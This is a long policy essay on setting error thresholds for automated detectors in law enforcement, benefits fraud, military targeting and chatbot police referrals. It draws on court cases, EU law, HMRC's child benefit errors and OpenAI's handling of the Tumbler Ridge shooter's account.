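By these averages, the loose list in the running example, with a precision of 7.4%, would not justify even stopping people in the street. The tight list, at 50%, might barely justify searching the people on it. But 50% is an average for the list, and an officer needs probable cause for each person, so searching those who score just above the tight threshold could be unlawful.

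The judges broadly agreed on reasonable doubt. Their 90% is close to the figure that *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami et al.) traces to Blackstone's ratio. They disagreed widely about the standards that govern police. If their answers for probable cause followed a bell curve, about a sixth would accept a probability below 33% and another sixth would require more than 66%. In McCauliff's earlier survey of federal judges, the answers ranged from 10% to 90%. Whether a search is lawful may therefore depend on which judge reviews it.

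### Why courts avoid numbers

The US Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men in it, and the court allowed them to arrest all three. If only one of the men was responsible, the chance that each man was guilty was about a third. The case suggests that probable cause can be well below 50%, but it doesn't prove that a third is always enough, because the court thought all three might have been involved.

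In *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2011), the legal scholar Orin Kerr defends the court's refusal to give a number. He imagines that police want to search one student's room at Harvard, and their only evidence is a reliable study that found marijuana in 60% of Harvard's dormitory rooms. Most people hesitate to approve the search, and Kerr thinks they are right, because police usually tell a judge only about the steps that produced evidence. For example, undercover officers might already have linked half of the rooms to drugs, and this room might be in the other half. If 90% of the linked rooms contained marijuana, only 30% of the others would.

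Kerr argues that a judge who had to compare a probability, such as 60%, with a numerical standard would concentrate on the arithmetic and stop wondering what the police had left out. Under a vague standard, the judge can still consider what might be missing. This is a reasonable argument about warrant applications, where a judge hears only one side. It is weaker when an agency uses the same detector thousands of times, because the agency can measure the detector's precision and a court can order the agency to disclose checks that came back negative.

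### The drug-sniffing dog

The Supreme Court considered how to judge a detector's reliability in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw). In 2006 Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, Aldo signalled again, and the search turned up nothing of interest.

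Florida's highest court ruled that police had to produce records of a dog's work on patrol, including how often it had signalled when there were no drugs. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts should weigh all the evidence rather than impose a fixed checklist, and that controlled tests are a better guide than patrol records. Officers don't search the cars a dog ignores, so patrol records omit its misses. If a dog has done well in a proper test and the defendant doesn't contest this, the court should find probable cause. Defendants can still challenge the test, ask about the dog's record on patrol, or argue that the officer prompted the alert.

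Kagan was right that patrol records hide a dog's misses, but probable cause depends on how often its alerts on the road are right, and a controlled test doesn't show that. Suppose a dog detects drugs in 90% of the cars that contain them and wrongly signals at 5% of the others. If half of the cars in the test contain drugs, about 95% of its alerts will be right. If only 1 car in 50 on the road contains drugs, about 27% of its alerts there will be right. Officers tend to use dogs when a driver already seems suspicious, as Harris did, so the base rate may be higher than that, and patrol records are the natural place to check.

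The court also counted an alert to a lingering smell as correct, because a dog detects odours and cannot tell whether the drugs are still there. By that definition, a true case is a car that smells of drugs. An innocent driver who has just bought the car from a drug user would probably call the alert a false alarm.

### Limiting searches of innocent people

Police can search many innocent people even when precision is high, if the offence is common. In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) changes Kerr's example so that police ask to search all the Harvard rooms. If 6,000 students live there and 60% have drugs, the evidence seems to satisfy probable cause, but police would search the rooms of 2,400 innocent students.

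Courts would normally reject the request because the evidence is not "individualized", or specific to each student. Bambauer replies that all evidence about a suspect is a matter of probability. She thinks the requirement has been useful because it confined police to methods such as tips and personal observation, which are too slow to reach most people. Because software removes that limit, she wants courts to consider the "hassle rate", the share of innocent people whom police stop or search, as well as the hit rate. If police act on every flag, the hassle rate equals the false-alarm rate.

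Police could keep the hassle rate low by choosing at random among the people who meet the standard. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, describes an officer who lists ten randomly chosen rooms and promises to search no others. Police would then search about four innocent students instead of 2,400, with the same expected hit rate. A random choice also addresses part of Kerr's objection, because police can have no hidden reason for picking a particular room.

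A limit on the hassle rate adds little when the trait is rare and precision is high. In the running example there are only 1,000 true cases, so a list with a precision of at least 50% can contain no more than 1,000 innocent people, or about 0.1% of all innocent people. If precision is low, a hassle limit alone can be too weak. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 14,400 families, which is only 0.2% of families receiving Child Benefit. Bambauer's proposal avoids this problem by also requiring a good hit rate. Courts would still have to decide what hassle rate is too high and which population to divide by, and she expects them to resist setting precise limits.

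### Doubt in war

A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter without showing that the fighter has committed a crime, so the main legal question is whether the target is a fighter. Under the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023.

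Governments and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, almost no attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect troops. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that the standard can't be as strict as in a criminal trial and should reflect how much certainty is reasonably achievable in the circumstances.

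Neither position includes a percentage. Even if Lavender's reported precision of 90% was correct, there was a 1 in 10 chance that a marked person had no affiliation with Hamas, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is substantial doubt. The duty to verify is easier to apply. If an hour of checking would reduce the doubt and the attack can wait, officers should check, however high the score.

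American policy has sometimes been stricter than the treaty. In 2013 President Obama approved guidance for strikes on terrorism suspects outside designated war zones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the guidance required "near certainty" about the target's identity and near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The president could override these requirements.

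President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. As a general principle, his rules still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but The New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. Men are also the civilians analysts are most likely to mistake for fighters. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* accuses his administration of abandoning any meaningful constraint.

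In October 2022 President Biden restored both of Obama's tests, according to Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules*. Strikes outside conventional war zones also needed the president's permission (Kokotakis 2023). On 30 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's policy and reinstated his own first-term rules, which have governed such strikes since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The boat strikes seem to follow a looser standard, since Pentagon officials told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people aboard.

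Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* calls the practical meaning of near certainty an open question, and notes that a strike in Somalia under that standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. One such case doesn't show that commanders ignored the standard. If near certainty means a 95% chance that no civilian will be harmed, about 5 in every 100 strikes will harm one even when commanders judge the odds correctly. If commanders are right only 70% of the time when they feel nearly certain, about 30 will. To find out how often commanders are right, the military would have to thoroughly investigate a sample of strikes, including those it believes went well.

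### Europe's air passengers

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a detector whose error rate it knew. Under a 2016 law, airlines send the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to national police units. The units' computers compare the details with databases and with travel patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime, and staff check any matches. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law.

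When staff checked the people the system identified in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were wrong matches, so precision was at most 17%. The court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but did not strike down the law. It found that the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, and that the system's suitability essentially depended on how well the human review worked. This fits the cost rule to some extent, because many of these false alarms ended with an official looking more closely at a passenger's data.

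The court did impose strict conditions. Police units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert. They must set the patterns in advance and aim them at people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The patterns must account for facts that suggest innocence as well as guilt. They may not directly or indirectly put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. Units must also review the patterns regularly and use their experience to reduce false positives as much as possible.

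The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned that staff might not be able to tell why such a system had flagged someone, which would make human review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective way to challenge the result. The ruling is less clear about a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed until a person approves a new version.

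A person must check each match before a unit passes it on, and authorities may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on automated processing alone. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reviewers also need clear and objective criteria, and passengers must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

The German government gave more recent figures in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), its answer to questions from members of parliament.

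| Germany, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from database matches | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 100,406 |
| Of these, cases about wanted objects | 76,204 |
| Actions after officers found a wanted person | 12,819 |
| Arrests on entry | 982 |

The reviewers confirmed about 41% of the cases. This is well above the EU's one in six, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the EU's counts people and Germany's includes wanted objects. Among the roughly 24,200 cases passed on that did not concern objects, officers found a wanted person and acted in about half. In the rest, the passenger may have missed the flight or turned out to be somebody else. Arrests on entry amount to 0.4% of all cases, but many alerts are requests to locate, watch or check a person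 without arresting them.

Early results in Austria were much worse. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reports that the system produced about 490 hits a day in its first months in 2019, and that staff had confirmed only 51 in total by mid-May, well below 1% of hits.

The German figures reveal almost nothing about how well the patterns work, although patterns are the only part of the system meant to find people the police are not already seeking. Patterns produced fewer than 2% of the cases, and the government does not report how many of those were upheld on review. The overall share upheld would be about 41% whether all of the pattern matches were upheld or none were.

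The EU court also restricted which flights police may screen. A country may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select routes or airports for which there are specific grounds. This selection should also raise the base rate among the passengers screened. By the end of 2025, Germany was processing every incoming route from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing ones. The government says it chooses them by a risk assessment, so whether this is lawful depends on how strong that assessment is.

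### Secret models and automated scores

In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using a fraud detector called SyRI, although the court did not know how often it was wrong. SyRI combined records from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not disclose the model or its indicators, and it did not automatically tell people when the system flagged them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because nobody outside could check how the system worked or whether it was biased against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the government had used it. So a government can lose such a case by keeping its detector secret, even if the detector is accurate.

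EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU court applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

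This reasoning makes it harder for an organisation to escape the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A country can still authorise automated scores by law if it provides safeguards. Police fall under a separate EU law with a similar restriction, and the data protection rules do not cover national security.

### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" matters because a police force could argue that an officer's own assessment takes its system outside the ban. The ban covers only predictions of offending. A list like Chicago's first one could fall under it if police used the scores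 to predict who would shoot someone, but not if they used them only to predict who would be shot.

The Act classes many other systems for policing, public benefits and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the ban on predicting crime from profiling applies but the high-risk duties do not. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

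### Does any law fix a maximum error rate?

None of these laws does. The high-risk rules will require providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum figure and doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. Unless regulators or technical standards require precision as the measure, a provider could describe the running example's loose detector as 99% accurate.

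Probable cause comes closer, because it implies a minimum chance that a search will find something. If that minimum is between a third and a half, no more than two-thirds of searches should find nothing in the long run. But judges apply the standard to one search at a time and seldom see the totals. The EU court did see a total, and it told governments to reduce false positives as much as possible but didn't say how many would be too many.

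## Who should set the threshold, and how?

The law rules out some thresholds but leaves many open, so somebody still has to choose. Leaving this to an agency's technical staff is a problem because the choice involves a value judgment. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought a scientist should be much surer that a drug contains no deadly dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

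Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences of a mistake. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so a scientist often couldn't say how bad a mistake would be. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has already accepted the hypothesis that it is 90%. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

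Jeffrey's division of labour suits the last stage of a detector quite well. Data scientists can supply calibrated probabilities, and officials can then choose one threshold for sending a letter and another for stopping a payment. It works less well for the steps before the score exists. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, and disagreed about which growths were cancers. Calling more of the borderline growths cancer raises the risk of false alarms and lowers the risk of misses.

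An investigator who labels an ambiguous benefit claim as fraud makes the same kind of judgement. If the agency trains a model on those labels, they affect every probability the model produces, and the official who sets the threshold never sees them. So although Jeffrey's reply shows that technical staff need not choose the threshold, their own work still involves value judgements.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

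OpenAI faced such a choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a user's account. The company's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The law professor Michael Geist writes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that employees discussed what to do. They banned the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

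On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (date and toll from Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and threatened to regulate the company if it did not change. O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February, two days after the meeting.

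O'Leary explained in the letter that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, to allow for the possibility that a user was about to attack someone without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system, and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name.

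In June 2025, the automated system flagged the account, but the reviewers decided that the case did not meet their standard for calling the police. A lower threshold in the system would therefore not have changed the outcome.

O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company had probably begun loosening them before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones and, from what it has said, would then have reported this user. An operator who changes a threshold should check whether the new one would change any earlier decisions, at least in the most serious cases.

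### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a police report. Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post mentions no way to contest a referral to the police.

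OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026, in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post omits which countries received them, how many led to arrests and how the total compares with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post also omits the number of banned accounts.

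OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals work. Rijo summarises one of them, about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

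Nobody may ever know whether this referral was a correct flag. It may have stopped the man from killing his son, or he may have lost 54 days of freedom over fantasies he would never have acted on. The son's survival is consistent with both, so the police would have to judge the referral from other evidence, such as a weapon the man had bought or an earlier threat.

OpenAI is also introducing milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it shuts down a teenager's account over violence. These measures need much weaker evidence than a police referral, so they make it easier to keep the standard for referrals high.

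### A false-alarm rate for 1.2 billion people

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Suppose that 1 user in a million is planning serious violence and reveals it in conversation. That would be 1,200 people. If a detector finds 80% of them, it produces 960 correct flags, and the number of false alarms depends on its false-alarm rate:

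| False-alarm rate | Users wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 0.008% |
| 0.05% | 600,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.001% | 12,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.0001% | 1,200 | 44% |

At the 1% rate of the running example's loose threshold, the detector would flag more people than live in Belgium. To reach even that example's 7.4% precision, it could wrongly flag only 1 user in 100,000. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the company may count some people more than once because they have several accounts or devices, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Fewer real users would mean fewer false alarms, but precision would stay the same if would-be attackers were just as common among them.

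Human review can bring these numbers down if the company pays for enough of it. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01% of users in a quarter, reviewers would have 120,000 innocent people to clear. At half an hour each, that would take 60,000 hours, or about 120 reviewers working full time that quarter.

OpenAI's two hundred referrals in a quarter amount to about 1 for every 6 million weekly users, so the rate of wrongful referrals must be tiny even if every referral was wrong. But the precision, or the share of referrals that were correct, could be anything from zero to 100%, and it matters most to the people whom the company reports.

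### How one visible miss moves a threshold

If a chatbot company flags a user but does nothing more, and he then commits a mass shooting, the public soon learns that the company had flagged him. When police question a harmless user, perhaps about a violent story he was writing, the public seldom hears of it, and the user may not even know that the company reported him. An operator that responds to the errors it hears about will therefore keep loosening its criteria for reporting users.

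Suppose OpenAI referred 2,000 users a quarter to the police instead of 200, and 1% of the additional 1,800 were planning violence. The police would get 18 more chances to prevent an attack, and the company would report 1,782 more people who were not planning one. This might be the right choice, but the company would hear about any attack the police prevented and probably very little about the 1,782.

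The shooting doesn't prove that the decision in June 2025 was unreasonable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users with similar conversations would go on to kill, and a police visit would stop half of them. Police would then make 2,000 visits for each attack they prevented. If each attack would have killed eight people, that is 250 visits per life saved, which many people would accept if each visit were a short, polite conversation. Far fewer would accept 2,000 armed raids, or 2,000 people held for 54 days. OpenAI decides only whether to give the police a name, so it has to set the threshold without controlling what the police do next.

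Lawsuits could push the threshold lower still. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September 2026. They allege that the company flagged the shooter's account and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that the claims are untested in court and that no court has applied such a duty to warn to an AI company. The province's attorney general also says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were.

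If the province wins, chatbot companies could end up like the banks in Takáts's model, which paid heavily for misses and little for needless reports. A company that expected to pay $100 million for an attack by someone it hadn't reported, and spent $1,000 on each referral, would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing one. Fear of losing customers would restrain the company somewhat, since people who expect their chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it.

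Geist objects to this loss of privacy. He accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but he opposes forcing companies to monitor what users write and to report them on weaker evidence. Users could face police investigations or worse over private conversations. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write. Geist wants companies to publish their criteria and the total number of people they report. If those criteria proved too strict, he would want the government to draw up uniform ones.

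Geist is right that the public should know the standard before anyone lowers it. He asked for numbers like the figure of 200, but that total doesn't show how often OpenAI was right. OpenAI would also need to publish what the police found and how many similar users it banned without reporting them.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. Possessing or uploading such material is itself a crime, whereas a violence referral is usually a prediction of one, so the much larger number of child abuse reports doesn't show that OpenAI reports too few potential attackers. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing error rates for its referrals.

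### From the vendor to the people affected

OpenAI built its detector, set the threshold and decided which users to report. Governments usually divide these tasks among different bodies, so they have more options for who sets the threshold.

The vendor knows best how its software behaves at different thresholds, and a default at least prevents an inexperienced customer from choosing an absurd one. But a vendor seldom knows how common the trait is in a customer's population, or what the customer will do to the people the software flags. False positives and missed cases harm the vendor only through lost sales.

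In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that vendors often end up making such decisions anyway. When an American agency writes a rule, it generally has to give reasons and let the public comment. When it buys a machine-learning system, it follows purchasing procedures, which cover matters such as price and fair competition. The system may contain choices as important as any rule, including how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, yet neither the agency's experts nor the public has examined them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policy, giving reasons and involving the public, and to buy systems whose settings people can see and challenge. This would slow down purchases, so the full process is best reserved for choices that change what happens to people.

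An agency needs its own data scientists to calculate how many true cases and false alarms each threshold would produce. But they have no authority to decide how many innocent people may be flagged to find one more true case. They can make that decision without noticing if they choose the threshold that maximises accuracy or the Youden index.

Operational commanders know things that a fixed rule can't account for, such as whether an attack is under way or whether officers have time to check a match. Their superiors also press them for results. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face matching and lowered it again within about a month because forces were getting fewer leads.

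The head of an agency is better placed to set the threshold because they receive complaints about both false alarms and misses, which gives them a reason to weigh the two errors. They can also match the threshold to the budget for reviewers. But their incentive is imperfect, since ministers may judge them by savings, arrests or the last disaster. At HMRC, no senior official was responsible for the whole child benefit exercise, so nobody had even this imperfect incentive.

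A legislature has the strongest claim to decide how to divide harm between the citizens who gain from a threshold and those who lose. But legislators are slow and often react to a recent tragedy. A threshold score written into law would soon be outdated, because a new software version can change what a score of 0.6 means. Legislators can more usefully set a minimum level of evidence for each action, or cap the number of innocent people an agency may subject to it.

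An independent regulator has no quota to fill and can compare many operators, but it can only act on what it knows. Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the police's face-matching software more than a year after the police did. Canada may soon try this with chatbots. Its Bill C-34 would create a regulator (Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*) and require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). An advocate quoted in the latter article thinks the bill's effectiveness depends on details not yet worked out. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September she asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies accountable (The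 Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

The people a detector screens know how a false alarm harms them. A parent can explain better than an analyst what happens when a benefit payment doesn't arrive. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some of its model's inputs, but they failed to stop the project. But if the people being screened set the threshold, those harmed by misses may be left out. A council of welfare recipients does not represent taxpayers, and the future victims of a shooting don't know they will be victims. In a war, the people at risk have no say in the threshold.

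The best arrangement gives different parts of the decision to different people. The legislature could fix the minimum evidence for each action. The agency head could then choose and sign a ratio that weighs false alarms against misses, after hearing from people who would bear each. Data scientists could translate the ratio into a score, and a regulator could check their work. Commanders could raise the threshold on their own authority, for example when too few reviewers are at work, but would need the agency head's permission to lower it. Waiting for permission would mean missing some true cases in emergencies, which is a reason to have someone available at night who can give it.

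Chatbot companies don't fit this arrangement well, because their users live in many countries and the police who receive a user's name may have standards the company never considered. A common rule for referrals would at least stop each company from inventing its own. The rule should also cover what the police may do with a name, since the right threshold depends on those powers.

### Should a flag ever lead to a killing?

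Some people would restrict how scores can be used for certain actions, whatever the threshold. The National Research Council takes a moderate position, that nobody should be arrested or denied rights because of a data-mining result alone. This allows an arrest if investigators find enough other evidence. A stricter position is that a score should never be the starting point for some actions, above all killing, even if people collect more evidence afterwards.

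Supporters of the stricter view, a ban, point to what tends to happen after a person is flagged. Reviewers trust the machine too much, commanders ask for more names, and the checks shrink until an officer spends 20 seconds on each person. If the person is killed, no appeal can correct a mistake, and there may be no investigation to discover it. Supporters can reasonably conclude that a ban is easier to enforce than a promise of careful review.

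Opponents can reply that investigations often start with a tip or a hunch that is less reliable than a good detector. If a flag leads analysts to watch a building and they see men firing rockets from it, forbidding a strike because the lead came from a computer seems perverse.

One possible test is to remove the score from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence would be enough. The rockets pass this test, but a resemblance to a militant's phone use doesn't. The test also has to account for how many people analysts examined. If they look closely at the 9,990 innocent people on the loose list, and 1 innocent person in 1,000 happens to have a history that looks damning, they will find about ten such people. Each file might seem convincing to someone who didn't know that analysts had searched thousands of others to find it.

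For strikes on unidentified people, the stricter view seems right in practice. Evidence added after the flag is usually more behaviour of the same ambiguous kind, so later checks can't provide the safeguard that the moderate view expects. For actions that officials can reverse, such as withholding a payment, a ban would give up the benefits of screening to prevent harms that a letter and a month's notice can mostly avoid.

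### A procedure for choosing a threshold

Auditors, statisticians and legal scholars have proposed most of the parts of a sound procedure, and agencies have tried several of them separately.

An operator should first specify the action, because the same score may justify a letter but not a suspension. HMRC did this late, and its false alarms did much less harm once it asked for evidence before suspending payments.

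The next step is to estimate the base rate by investigating a random sample of the population the detector will screen. The US tax authority's random audits show how much this can reveal, and HMRC's pilot used a random sample of claimants to estimate how many matches would be correct. That estimate was useful until HMRC changed the data and the order of the checks. After a change like this, the operator has to repeat the test, because the result depends on the whole process and not only the software.

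Somebody should then state the cost ratio in writing. Agencies seem to avoid this step more than any other. The auditors came close when they advised HMRC to define its risk appetite, but they proposed no figure. Officials may fear a headline saying that their department considers one fraud as bad as 30 wrongly accused families. But their threshold already implies such a ratio, and writing it down lets others object before the families lose money. Officials who find a ratio offensive can instead publish a cap on false alarms and the number of misses they expect it to cause.

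From these the operator can publish how many right and wrong flags it expects. It should give numbers of people, because HMRC's forecast of "fewer than 1%" hid the possibility of 69,000 families. It can do this even if the base rate is uncertain, as the running example shows:

| True cases per million people | Loose threshold: right and wrong flags | Tight threshold: right and wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
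| 500 | 400 and 9,995 | 250 and 500 |
| 1,000 | 800 and 9,990 | 500 and 500 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 and 9,980 | 1,000 and 499 |

The number of correct flags changes fourfold from the top row to the bottom, while the number of false ones hardly changes, because nearly everyone is innocent in every row. An agency that knows its detector's false-alarm rate can therefore tell the public fairly accurately how many innocent people it will flag, even if it has little idea how many people are guilty.

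Operators more often publish results afterwards. The Met reports the alerts from each deployment and Germany reports its passenger matches. Outsiders can use these figures to find weaknesses, such as the gap between alerts and arrests, but the figures don't show in advance how many errors the operator considers acceptable.

Few organisations have tried leaving the threshold to people without output targets. The board that reviewed HMRC's pilot came closest, but HMRC could drop the employment check without telling the board. Outside control works only if the outside body has to approve later changes as well as the original plan.

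Every change to the system should be recorded, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. The Met publishes the threshold for each live deployment, so anyone can see whether the force has lowered it. The police chiefs would not say which threshold they used for searches of custody photographs, so the public could not make the same check. A log of thresholds alone would have missed HMRC's mistakes, because HMRC changed the length of the search window and the order of the checks. The record should cover those settings too, along with the definition of a true case, the training data and the time reviewers have for each person.

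Finally, the operator should decide before starting what result would make it stop. Amsterdam halted its welfare model after a disappointing pilot, which limited the damage to a few months and about half a million euros. HMRC had expected about 61% of the people it suspended to be ineligible. It could have resolved to follow a random 100 of its first cases to the end and stop if fewer than 50 were ineligible. This rule would have halted the programme about 1 time in 100 if the true share was 61%, as expected, and about 98 times in 100 if it was only 39%.

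If HMRC had paused at 2,000 enquiries, waited for the results and then stopped, it would have avoided suspending payments to about 13,000 of the 14,400 eligible families affected. It would have had to wait beyond the first results, because the first cases to close were unrepresentative.
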